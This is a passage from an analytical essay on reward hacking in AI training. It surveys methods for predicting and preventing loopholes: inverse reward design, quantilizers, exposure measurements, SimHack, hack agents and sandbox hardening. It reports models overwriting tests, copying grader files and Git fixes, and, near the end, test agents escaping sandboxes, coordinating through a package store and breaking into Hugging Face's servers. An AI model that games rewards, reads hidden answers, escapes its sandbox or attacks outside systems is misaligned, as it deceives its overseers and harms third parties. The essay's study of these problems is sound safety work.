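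As a system improves in training, its proxy score becomes more predictable. Chess programmers score their program on winning, which is also what they want, so a predictable score means predictable success. The CoastRunners team could have been equally confident that a strong enough learner would collect many points, but they could not have predicted from this whether it would race. The RandomBlue comparison also suggests that when a well-trained boat turns away from the course, its designers should look for a source of points before they blame poor training.

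In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) makes the stronger claim that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system more intelligent than any human, even with full knowledge of its final goals. His proof, which also appears in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), is by contradiction. A person who could accurately predict the system's decisions could make the same decisions and would therefore be as intelligent as the system, but the system is by definition more intelligent than any person.

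This proof shows less than it seems to, because a person can predict some of a system's actions without matching its overall intelligence. Someone who has watched a hundred earlier runs may guess the next action correctly without understanding why it works. *On Controllability of AI* concedes that statistical prediction can do better than chance. The proof also doesn't explain the surprises that researchers have recorded so far. A policy that steers a boat in circles is not more intelligent than its designers, who failed to predict the circling because training had tried far more routes through the game than they had.

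The chess analogy has limits. Arbital notes that the unpredictability may disappear in a very simple, closed domain where people already know the best play. In noughts and crosses, for example, no program can surprise an expert with a better move. Chess also has a clear boundary. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observes that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it will not reach out and upset the board. Designers of training runs often lack that assurance. The StarCraft units walked out of the area their designers considered the game, and Bird and Layzell's circuit picked up signals from computers across the room. Where designers can enforce a boundary, they rule out everything beyond it without predicting any moves. Riedmiller's team did this by training its second controller without access to the disputed coils.

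### Outcomes missing from the list

Unpredictable moves would be less of a problem if designers could list all their possible results. In the standard theory of rational choice, a decision maker has such a list, gives each outcome a probability and a value, and chooses the action with the highest average value. The probabilities add up to 1, so an outcome missing from the list gets none. Bayes' rule does not help, because it only redistributes probability among outcomes that already have some.

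Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, model how probabilities change when the list of known outcomes grows. In their theory, a newly discovered outcome takes probability from the old ones in proportion, so their relative odds stay the same. A team might begin by giving its boat an 80 percent chance of racing well and a 20 percent chance of racing badly. If it then learns that boats can circle for points and gives circling a 50 percent chance, the other two fall to 40 and 10 percent, still four to one. The rule does not determine how much probability to give circling.

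Sometimes people know about both an action and an outcome, but not that one can lead to the other. Karni and Vierø give the example of French doctors in Panama, who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes bred in the bowls and spread yellow fever. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever, but did not know that mosquitoes carried the disease. The NetHack loophole similarly involved two ordinary parts of the software, hallucinations and the check for the Oracle. A designer who checks features one at a time can miss a loophole that needs two of them.

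In this first model, the decision maker believes after every discovery that her list is now complete, however often she has been wrong. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) drops that assumption by adding an outcome x, meaning "none of the above". In its example, two medications may each succeed or fail, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 possible combinations. If each drug may also have an effect that nobody can yet describe, there are 3 × 3 = 9 combinations, and five of them include x.

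The decision maker can then give x a probability and a value like any other outcome. In simplified form, the expected value of an action becomes

Σ pᵢuᵢ + pₓuₓ,

where pᵢ and uᵢ are the probabilities and values of the outcomes she can describe. Take a run with a 90 percent chance of a result worth 10 points, a 5 percent chance of a known failure worth −10, and a 5 percent chance of something the team has not thought of. The describable outcomes contribute 8.5 points. If the unknown outcome would cost 20 points, the run is still worth 7.5, but if it would cost 1,000 points the value falls to −41.5. A team running a simulation can therefore afford to be vague about x, while a team working with a reactor has to settle how bad x could be.

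Neither team can get its numbers from the theory. For Karni and Vierø, the value of x represents a person's attitude to the unknown, such as fear or excitement, and an observer could infer it from that person's choices. Two people with very different attitudes can both satisfy the axioms. A record of past discoveries doesn't settle which numbers to use either. Karni and Vierø point out that each newly explored region of the Earth left less to explore, whereas the discovery of atoms and of the structure of DNA made people aware of how much more they did not know. Designers who close a loophole may be in either position.

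### Reading the reward as evidence

Some safeguards do not require anyone to name the missing outcome. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat its reward function as evidence about what its designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, a designer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She tests her reward function on maps of grass and dirt. It never occurs to her that the robot might meet lava, so her reward function gives no sensible value for lava, and a robot that follows it literally may drive into it.

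The method describes a route by its features, such as the number of steps on each terrain, and a reward function by a weight for each feature. It then assigns every possible set of true weights w a probability:

P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of those weights before anyone has seen the proxy. The vector φ̃ holds the average features of the routes that the proxy produces on the training maps, so w·φ̃ measures how good those routes would be if w were the true weights. β represents how competent the designer is, and Z(w) adjusts for how well other proxies would have done under the same weights. Since the training maps contain no lava, the lava entry in φ̃ is zero, and the weight w gives to lava has no effect on w·φ̃. Alice's choice of proxy therefore provides no evidence about the lava weight, and the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

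In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' method, the robot then plans cautiously: it draws a sample of plausible weights and chooses the route whose worst result across the sample is best. Suppose a shortcut over lava saves 5 points compared with a detour, and the sampled values for crossing lava are −50, 0 and +10. In the worst case, the shortcut scores 45 points less than the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

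Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on small grid maps, measuring how often a robot ran into lava. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, while 5 percent of each test map was lava. To imitate reward hacking, they gave some robots two sensors that agreed during training but disagreed on lava, which one sensor registered as grass and the other as the target. Robots using the new method mostly avoided the lava and headed for the target on which both sensors agreed. In a harder version, the robot had no lava indicator, only 50 raw measurements per square. The method still did well when the proxy was computed directly from those measurements. When a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, the task became much harder for both the new method and robots that followed the proxy literally. The literal robots did worse because the classifier was fairly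 likely to label at least one lava square as a target. The new method did worse because it relied on behaviour planned from the classifier's labels, which are not a simple weighted sum of the raw measurements. This made it harder to find weights that matched the behaviour and to estimate the uncertainty in them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things, such as a giant pot of gold. They suggest that the robot should ask the designer in such cases. Their method also needs a starting set of reward functions that contains something close to the true one. If the robot saw terrain only as mixtures of red, green and blue, simple weights on those colours would probably not express what the designer, Alice, wants. The method's model of her mistakes is also simple, and doesn't account for a designer who errs in the same direction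 every time.

Another weakness, which the boat race shows, is that the method assumes the proxy led to good behaviour in the training environment. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps this assumption. It is reasonable for Alice's lava-free maps, but the boat found its lagoon in the same game the team trained it on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that their approximation treats the proxy's training behaviour as expert demonstrations, so in CoastRunners it would treat a burning boat going in circles as a demonstration of what the team wanted. The method can protect against loopholes that first appear after training, provided somebody has checked that the behaviour during training was acceptable.

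### Limiting the search for a high score

Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must in practice prevent reward hacking by restricting the available policies or by controlling how strongly the system optimises. They mention the quantilizer, proposed by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as one of the alternatives. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the quantilizer, describes a system told to make money on the stock market. If the system maximises profit, it gives no weight to whether it causes a market crash.

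A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, a way of choosing actions that the designers already consider fairly safe, such as copying what people do. It ranks these actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how often the base distribution would have chosen it. With q = 0.05, it picks from the best-scoring 5 percent. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as before, which here means 20 times. If c(a) is the harm that action a does, and harm is never negative, then

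expected harm of the quantilizer = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (B(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) × expected harm of the base distribution,

where Q(a) and B(a) are the probabilities of the action under the quantilizer and the base distribution. If the base distribution has an expected cost of 0.001, the quantilizer's is at most 0.001/0.05 = 0.02. Nobody has to know which actions are harmful or why. The worst case, in which all the harmful actions are in the top 5 percent, is already included in the bound.

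A quantilizer for CoastRunners could use recorded human games as its base. If one player in 1,000 discovered the lagoon and outscored everyone else, a system that picked the highest-scoring game would circle there every time, but the quantilizer would circle in only 2 percent of games. In the rest it would copy one of the other high-scoring players, most of whom would presumably be racing.

The bound is only as reliable as the estimate of the base cost. A figure of 0.001 may be easy to defend for routine actions that people have performed many thousands of times, but nobody has such a record for a new kind of machine. Even a correct bound may be too weak. If a cost of 1 represents a disaster, the quantilizer may raise the probability of that disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, which an operator might accept in a game but probably not in a reactor.

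If a task is so difficult that only one base action in a million solves it, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 will nearly always fail. Reducing q to one in a million would make success likely but would also raise the bound on the expected cost from 0.02 to 1,000. The bound also compounds if the system quantilizes each step of a plan separately. With q = 0.05, a harmful ten-step sequence could be up to 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, times as likely as under the base distribution, so the guarantee is useful only if the system ranks whole plans. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks that people can already do fairly well and where a modest improvement is enough.

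### Changing the instructions and leaving the score alone

Language models offer another option because they act on written instructions. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, leaves the flawed scoring in place and changes the instructions used in training. The model first answers prompts that discourage misbehaviour. The developers then replace those prompts with ones that permit it, and train the model on the same answers.

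Suppose a programming task gives full marks to any answer that passes the tests, including one that overwrites them. The developers tell the model to solve the problem honestly, and most of its answers do. They then train it on these answers as if the instruction had allowed it to tamper with the tests. An honest answer now teaches the model to behave well even when it has permission not to. If a dishonest answer earns a high score, the model learns to cheat when the instructions allow it, which is less harmful than learning to cheat without permission.

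The paper reports success in four settings. Recontextualization kept models from learning to satisfy evaluation criteria at the expense of the quality of their chat answers, write code that handled incorrect tests as special cases, overwrite the functions that evaluated their code, or become sycophantic (overly flattering or agreeable). The paper also reports that the models could still give useful answers.

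The method depends on instructions changing the model's behaviour. It could not have helped with the boat, which received no instructions, and it should help little with a model that cheats just as often when told not to. Developers do not have to name the loophole, but their prompts must describe misbehaviour well enough for the model to avoid it. A model that does not recognise an exploit as misbehaviour may use it under either prompt. The paper claims a reduction in gaming, but no upper limit on harm like the quantilizer's. The loophole also stays in the scoring, so a later model trained without the method could still find it.

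## Predicting and searching for loopholes before training

Skalse and colleagues' theorem does not show which flaw a particular system will use. In 2026, two research groups tried to predict this from measurements they made before training. Other teams built software agents to look for loopholes that nobody had listed.

### Which trick comes first

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a language model to solve mathematics problems while a second language model, the judge, accepted or rejected each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. Some judges accept answers that contain no mathematics, such as a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim that the answer is correct. Earlier researchers had published many such tricks, and Lyu and colleagues worked with 14 families of them.

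Training can reinforce a trick only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it, so they measured both. The judge's false-positive rate for a trick is the share of 471 test problems on which it accepts the trick as a correct answer. The policy's propensity is how often it produces the trick before training, which they estimated by sampling 16 answers to each of 250 problems. The product of the two rates is the trick's exposure. Multiplying exposure by the number of answers in a training step gives the number of rewards the trick should earn per step at the start:

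rewards per step = answers per step × propensity × false-positive rate

Suppose each step collects 256 answers. A trick that makes up 2 percent of the policy's answers and fools the judge 60 percent of the time earns 256 × 0.02 × 0.60 ≈ 3.1 rewards per step. A second trick fools the judge 90 percent of the time but makes up only 0.5 percent of answers, so it earns 256 × 0.005 × 0.90 ≈ 1.2. The first trick has the higher exposure, but someone who tested only the judge would worry more about the second.

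The policy, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced the tricks on its own in only 19 of 174,760 answers. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted them. Before each run, they fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with tricks. Each family of tricks made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the examples, and they rotated these shares across three starting policies so that every family had each share once. The judges stayed the same, so any difference between the starting policies had to come from propensity.

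The researchers did 36 main runs of 300 steps each. Twenty-four covered every combination of four judges, two problem sets (easy and hard) and the three starting policies. Nine more tested three other judges on the hard problems, and three control runs used policies without planted tricks. Every ten steps, the researchers tested the policy and measured the share of its answers that used a trick, were wrong and still passed. They counted a trick as exploited once this share had risen by at least five percentage points in two tests in a row.

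Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 runs, none of them controls. In all 12, the first trick to take off was the one with the highest exposure, which is the product of its false-positive rate and its propensity. That trick had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of the 12 runs and the highest propensity in 2. In 5 runs it had neither.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. One judge classified 97.9 percent of ordinary answers correctly but accepted a lone brace as an answer on 63 percent of problems. Another classified 93.3 percent correctly and accepted the brace on only 13 percent. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in a single run.

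The 12 successes are less impressive than they sound because all of those runs began from the same three policies. The false-positive rate alone also predicted exploitation fairly well. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, exposure ranked a randomly chosen exploited trick above a randomly chosen unexploited one 97 percent of the time, and the false-positive rate did so 94 percent of the time. Exposure improves most on the false-positive rate when the policy seldom tries the trick that best fools the judge.

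Lyu and colleagues tested that situation in six further runs. They planted only two tricks at a time, chosen so that exposure disagreed with one of the two simpler measures, and recorded their predictions before training. In one run, which closely resembled the example above, one trick had a propensity of 2.1 percent and a false-positive rate of 61 percent. For the other, the figures were 0.6 and 90 percent. In all six runs, exposure correctly predicted which trick the model would exploit first.

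They also predicted when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, it had begun at a step number roughly equal to 280 divided by the winning trick's rewards per step at the start. For the run just described, this gave step 82, with a 90 percent window from step 44 to step 153, and exploitation actually began at step 60. In all six runs, it began within the predicted window but earlier than the central prediction.

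Another four runs simulated a patch with a rule that rejected one trick outright. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited trick in three of these runs, and the false-positive rate did so in none. In two of the runs, the rule blocked the trick that had prevailed originally. Another trick replaced it, and exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later than before, so a designer who closes only the most likely loophole may gain very little time.

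### Hard problems and later takeovers

All the exploitation in the main runs happened on hard problems. The reason probably lies in the training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which judges each answer against other answers to the same problem. Here the groups had eight answers. If the judge accepts a share q of the group, each accepted answer receives an advantage, a number that sets how strongly training reinforces it, of

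√(7(1 − q) / 8q).

Early in training, the judges that could be fooled accepted about a fifth of answers on hard problems (q = 0.2), which gives an accepted answer an advantage of about 1.9. On easy problems they accepted nearly two thirds (q = 0.64), which gives an advantage of 0.7. An accepted trick therefore moves the policy more than twice as far when honest success is rare. On easy problems, tricks that should have earned up to 9.4 rewards per step never became common, while on hard problems 1.9 rewards per step was enough. The two sets of problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

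To become common, a trick also has to do better than the policy's average answer. In one of the four runs with a patch, the trick with the highest exposure stayed rare because the judge accepted it only 30 percent of the time, barely above the 26 percent rate for the policy's answers overall.

The same mechanism explains why exposure does not predict what happens later in a run. Suppose the trick with a 60 percent acceptance rate comes to fill most of each group. The average acceptance rate then approaches 60 percent, and a trick that the judge accepts 90 percent of the time starts to stand out. In six runs, another trick spread after the first, and each time the judge accepted the later trick more often. Three of these runs had two planted tricks, and in those the second had replaced the first by step 300.

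A takeover depends on whether the policy still produces the other trick by then. In the run that resembled the worked example, the policy had stopped producing it, and the 61 percent trick kept its lead. Designers can use a measurement from before training to identify the loophole that the policy will probably exploit first, but not to determine whether another will take over. If they look only at the end of the run, they may find a different loophole.

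### Simulating a training run

In *SIMHACK*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict when cheating would become dominant in models solving programming problems. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution but did not show the function, so a model could write its own lenient version and the scoring would accept it. Deng and colleagues define the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which the model cheats in at least half of its attempts.

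In their experiments, a model that cheated more often at the start sometimes took longer to reach onset than one that cheated less. The same starting model also reached onset at very different times when they changed the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of attempts per problem.

The number of attempts can matter because training can reinforce a cheat only if it occurs in at least one of them. If a model cheats on a problem 1 percent of the time, 16 attempts have a 15 percent chance of including at least one cheat, and 64 attempts have a 47 percent chance. The initial rates of different behaviours also don't show which one will spread. In a second environment, the prompt displayed a few example tests. Incomplete programs that happened to pass them were fairly common at first, and programs that hard-coded the expected outputs were much rarer, but the hard-coded programs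 came to dominate.

This does not contradict Lyu and colleagues' result. They compared tricks within a single run, where every trick faced the same training settings, and they took the judge's acceptance rate into account. Deng and colleagues compared whole runs with different settings, so they built a simulator, SimHack, that imitates the course of training:

1. The researchers train a small, cheap model several times and record which attempts were correct, which cheated and which did neither.
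2. They use these records to estimate how rewarding an attempt on one problem changes the model's behaviour on that problem and all the others.
3. They sample the larger model they are interested in, before training it, to estimate how often it solves each problem and how often it cheats.
4. The simulator selects problems in the planned order and draws random outcomes from the current probabilities.
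5. It compares the rewards within each group of attempts, as GRPO does, and updates the probabilities for every problem.
6. It repeats steps 4 and 5 until the planned run ends. A hundred such simulations give a range of possible onset times.

For each problem, the simulator tracks Δ, the amount by which training has shifted the logarithm of the odds of cheating against doing neither. It tracks a similar quantity for correct answers. Leaving out a smoothing term, each update is

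new Δ = (1 + ηA)Δ + ηb,

where η is the learning rate and A and b depend on the latest batch of attempts. A strengthens or weakens the shift that has already occurred, and b adds a new one, which may come from cheating on a different problem. Suppose a model cheats on a problem 1 percent of the time, solves it 19 percent of the time and does neither 80 percent of the time. If Δ rises from 0 to 1 and nothing else changes, the cheating rate becomes about 2.7 percent.

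In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to predict the median onset for a model with 4 billion under each of eight training recipes. They then trained the larger model ten times on each recipe, and the predictions were off by 11.3 percent on average. When they instead used five real runs of each recipe to predict the other five, the average error was 23.5 percent. The simulator also ranked the recipes from early to late onset more accurately than the real runs did, with a correlation of 0.85 against 0.67.

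Both methods had an error of exactly zero on one of the eight recipes. This would happen if cheating never became dominant, because Deng and colleagues then record the last training step as the onset. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is about 12.9 percent, still less than half that of the five real runs.

The project produced a dataset of 325 runs covering 33 training settings, but the tested simulator needed only ten of them. Those ten took about 133 hours on a graphics processor, and one run of the larger model took about 49 hours. Simulation therefore takes less computing time once a team wants to compare more than about three recipes, not counting the time needed to sample the larger model beforehand.

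Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four orderings of the training problems that it predicted would delay cheating. In real training, cheating began 96.6 percent later on average with these than with four ordinary orderings. An ordering that began with the easiest problems tended to make cheating begin earlier. They suggest this happens because the hard problems are left together at the end, where correct answers provide little competition to cheating. This agrees with what Lyu and colleagues found. A better ordering gives a team more useful training before it has to stop, but it doesn't remove the loophole.

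Both methods can predict only the use of loopholes that researchers have already listed and can detect. If Lyu and colleagues' policy had invented a trick outside the 14 families, they would have had no propensity or false-positive rate to multiply. SimHack learns how cheating spreads from runs in which a detector has already labelled it, and the target recipes must draw on the same pool of problems. Both projects used models far smaller than the leading ones, and Lyu and colleagues had to plant the tricks first. The listed tricks may also go out of date. Qwen3.8-27B, a newer judge they examined, accepted each of the 14 on at most 1.5 percent of problems, but it may have other, unlisted weaknesses.

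### Looking for what is not on the list

In *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi's LLM-Core team (2026) describes searching for unlisted loopholes before training much larger models, one of them with about a trillion parameters. In many of the training tasks, the model had to repair a fault in an existing software project, and automatic tests scored the repair. In early experiments, models had found and copied the published repair. The team responded by deleting leftover files that could reveal the solution, restricting network access and telling the models not to look up published fixes.

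It then gave the prepared environments to a "hack agent", a system for finding remaining ways to cheat. The team supplied examples of exploits from the early experiments, and the agent checked for these while looking for others. It found many that had never appeared in training and that the earlier cleanup had missed. The team fixed them and ran the agent again, which exposed more weaknesses. They repeated this until the agent could not find a successful exploit in any environment.

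To catch unlisted exploits, the team also had a coding agent attempt each task four times. An auditing agent worked out from the task description what a correct solution required, then looked for solutions that passed the tests but did not meet those requirements. The auditor can notice that something is wrong without knowing the trick in advance, but it will miss violations of any requirement it has misunderstood.

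During the training that followed, the share of attempts that the team confirmed as reward hacking stayed below 2 percent. The hack agent probably helped, but the team also cancelled the reward for every confirmed hack, which would have discouraged cheating by itself. Each training step used about 25,000 attempts, so there could still have been nearly 500 confirmed hacks per step.

Designers can also close whole kinds of loophole without finding the individual ones. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 language models on tasks such as searching server logs and speeding up programs. The standard environments had no deliberately planted weaknesses, but they followed common practice, which often leaves grading files where the model can read them. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log. It listed the files in its workspace, found one the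 grader used and copied the answers from it, which took two actions instead of about eight.

Thaman then applied four protective measures, separately and together:

| Protection | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Randomised file names or codes that must carry through the task | 5.2% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| Access to fewer files | 4.1% |
| Strict grading outside the model's workspace | 3.8% |
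| All four | 0.8% |

If each measure had removed its share of exploits independently of the others, about 1.3 percent of runs would still have contained an exploit. The actual rate with all four measures was lower, so they seem to have stopped largely different exploits. The models completed 82.8 percent of tasks with all four measures and 83.2 percent without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

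None of these measures required anyone to predict o3's shortcut. A designer who removes every file the task does not need will remove the one with the answers, even if they never considered that file.

All 13 models cheated more often on harder versions of the tasks, which offered the same opportunities to cheat but took more work to complete honestly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed no exploits on the standard tasks, but their rates on the harder versions were 1.8 and 1.2 percent. Neither of these two increases was statistically significant on its own. A team that tests its environment with easy tasks may therefore underestimate how often a model will cheat on harder ones.

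### Answers left in the code history

Designers of coding tasks should now expect that a model may find the solution in a project's history, because this loophole has recurred often. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test, asks models to fix real past faults in open-source software. Programmers have already fixed these faults, and they usually record a project's changes in Git, a version-control system. If the copy given to the model includes later changes, the model can read the official fix.

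In 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, published an account by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) of cheating in AI evaluations. It reports that users of SWE-bench Verified had found agents doing this. CAISI also found related cases in its own logs, in which models looked at newer versions of the code on GitHub or installed them with a package manager. According to NIST, successful solutions of this kind make up at least 0.1 percent of its SWE-bench Verified logs.

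The problem appeared again when Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained one model on several kinds of computer task in the *MACO-RL* project. They report that models retrieved fixes from the Git history in SWE-bench Verified. In another of their environments, CodeWorld, models recovered the target code from leftover build folders, other copies of the source and software caches. During one early run, this happened in 12.33 percent of all CodeWorld attempts and in 42.84 percent of those that earned a reward. Zhang and colleagues removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files from changes.

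Deleting later changes from the Git history, as Xiaomi's team also did, closes only one route to the answer. *MiMo-V2.6* describes a model that had to repair the testing program pytest, and that installed a newer release and read the corrected code. A designer who had heard only about the Git loophole could easily miss this one. Asking whether the model could reach any copy of the answer would give the designer a reason to check package managers, build folders and caches. The designer could also search the entire environment automatically for distinctive lines from the official solution.

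Logs of past attempts can reveal loopholes that nobody thought to check for. SWE-bench's maintainers publish logs of leaderboard submissions, and NIST notes that outsiders could use these to assess how much the Git loophole had affected earlier results. CAISI used language models to review the logs of its own evaluations. According to NIST, the models were given a list of known kinds of cheating for each test, plus an "other" category for anything that did not fit. Such a review comes too late to prevent cheating in the run it examines, but designers can use it to add new kinds of cheating to the list before the next run.

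### What an empty search shows

A search that finds no exploit can put a limit on how common exploits are, provided its attempts resemble the later ones. If an exploit has probability p in each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing none in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound on p at the 95 percent confidence level. For large n the answer is close to

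p = 3/n,

which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 attempts without an exploit, the upper bound is about 0.001. A training run with a million attempts could then still contain about 1,000 exploits.

Checking only a small sample leaves much more uncertainty about how many exploits were missed. To test the rules that detect cheating in the Reward Hacking Benchmark, Thaman read 50 runs that the rules had not flagged and found no exploits. By the rule of three, up to about 6 percent of unflagged runs could still contain one. That is several times the 0.8 percent exploit rate measured in the protected environments, so Thaman describes the measured rates as lower bounds.

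A bound on a trick's propensity is more useful when it takes many exploits to do harm. Lyu and colleagues calculate that a trick absent from all 4,000 of their samples has a propensity below 0.00075. Even if the judge always accepted such a trick, it would earn at most 0.19 rewards per step, a tenth of the lowest rate at which any trick took off in the main runs. In their experiment, a trick's absence from the samples was therefore good evidence that it would not be the first to spread. If a single exploit could cause lasting damage, the same bound would not be very reassuring, because a run of 76,800 answers like theirs could contain nearly 60 exploits.

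The rule of three does not apply directly to a hack agent, because the agent is trying to cheat and may behave quite differently from the policy in training. An agent more skilful than the policy finds exploits that the policy would seldom try, so if it finds none, that is stronger evidence against loopholes than the same number of ordinary attempts would be. If the policy becomes more capable than the agent, the agent's failure is weak evidence of what the policy will find.

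When a search does find exploits, the pattern of discoveries gives some information about those it has missed. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Good–Turing estimation takes the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once, N₁, and divides it by the total number of observations, n:

P(next observation is of a new kind) ≈ N₁/n.

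Suppose a hack agent succeeds 500 times and its exploits fall into 30 kinds, ten of which have appeared only once. The chance that the next successful exploit will be of a new kind is about 10/500, or 2 percent. If every kind had appeared many times, the estimate would be close to zero, and the team would have better grounds for stopping the search.

Good–Turing estimation can thus assign a probability to Karni and Vierø's "none of the above", but only for repeated draws from a source that stays the same. A team that repairs the environment after each round, as Xiaomi's did, changes the source and should not combine counts from different rounds. The estimate also depends on how finely the team sorts its discoveries. If the team groups all leaked answers into one kind, the number of kinds seen only once will fall, and so will the estimate, although the agent has found nothing more. Good–Turing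 estimation cannot be used if the search finds no successful exploits.

Counting also discards information about behaviours that nearly happened. For a given prompt, a language model assigns a probability to each possible output, including outputs that never appear in a sample. Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the probability that each prompt produces a particular unwanted behaviour. This probability is very low for most prompts but much higher for a few, and the highest values found grow predictably as one tests more prompts. Extending this trend let them forecast rare behaviours for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. For example, a developer might test a thousand prompts and estimate the risk from the worst of a million. The developer must still specify the behaviour in advance, so the method can estimate how often a known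 exploit will occur but cannot reveal an unknown one.

These estimates assume that the model stays the same, but training changes it toward whatever earns reward. An exploit that occurs once in 10,000 attempts has about a 74 percent chance of not appearing in a sample of 3,000. If training then doubled its frequency every ten steps, it would make up about 10 percent of attempts after 100 steps. With 256 attempts per step, however, the exploit would at first appear only about once every 39 steps, so the growth might begin late or never. This is one reason runs with identical settings can reach onset at different times.

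Lyu and colleagues' timing predictions show the effect on a small scale. In their six runs with two planted tricks, the winning trick was rewarded at two to three and a half times its starting rate before it counted as exploited. Exploitation therefore began after only 62 to 73 percent of the predicted number of steps. Remeasuring exposure during training would improve the estimate and might warn the team of a takeover, though this would be monitoring rather than advance prediction. Xiaomi's team kept auditing attempts throughout training for a similar reason, since a changing policy might find shortcuts the hack agent had missed.

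## What was known before the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Designers also learn about loopholes from earlier runs, if they recognise what they are seeing. Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were language models that could run commands on a computer. OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, dates the main events closely enough to compare what the agents had done by each point with what staff knew then.

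The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software weakness into a working attack. An agent proves it succeeded by submitting a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, environments meant to isolate the agents from the internet and the company's other systems. It turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from attacking software, to measure their full ability. The agents could still install software through Artifactory, a package store hosted on OpenAI's own network.

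### From the first notes to the intrusion

The trouble began in training runs unrelated to cybersecurity. On May 8 OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, which was to fill in a spreadsheet from online files it could not reach. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory. Four days later another agent left a note in Artifactory asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. The agents did not need to exploit a security flaw to do this, because OpenAI had given them shared credentials for Artifactory. By May 26 agents had also used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around that date an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also found cases of forbidden internet access. The report records no other observations by staff in May.

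On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over Artifactory through a new flaw. The next day, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

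Heavy use by the agents brought Artifactory down late on July 4. On July 5 responders found an unauthorised user account and add-on programs that could run commands, which showed that someone had taken over the whole service. They took it offline, replaced it with a rebuilt version, removed the shared credentials and blocked the paths the agents had exploited. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory, on July 6 and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7.

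By 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents had again reached a public website. That day they also set up a new message board, and on July 10 one of them found, in a public dataset, working credentials belonging to 14 Hugging Face users. At 04:38 on July 11, an agent first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server. Over the next two days, agents ran commands on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

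Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that OpenAI wrote the next day "in its capacity as a Hugging Face customer" to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI stopped the evaluation only on July 19, after an alert about a separate attack by agents on its own infrastructure. A day later, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Without the second attack, OpenAI might have taken even longer to connect its agents with Hugging Face.

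The answer to whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack differs for the agents' ability to carry it out, their inclination to try, the route they took, and the time OpenAI needed to notice.

### Ability and inclination

The models' ability to carry out the attack was the easiest part to foresee. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after OpenAI admitted responsibility, argues that benchmarks and expert assessments had led people to expect this ability, although the exact details of the attack would have been hard to predict. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had tested frontier models in realistic simulations of a company network. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models in the intrusion, consistently took over the whole network, which AISI estimated would take human experts several working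 days. Irregular, a company that evaluates cyber capabilities, reported that Sol had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software.

Epoch AI knew the outcome when it made its argument, but the argument relies on results from earlier tests. OpenAI also had evidence from its own network. By July 6, it had discovered the takeover of Artifactory and reported the flaw to JFrog.

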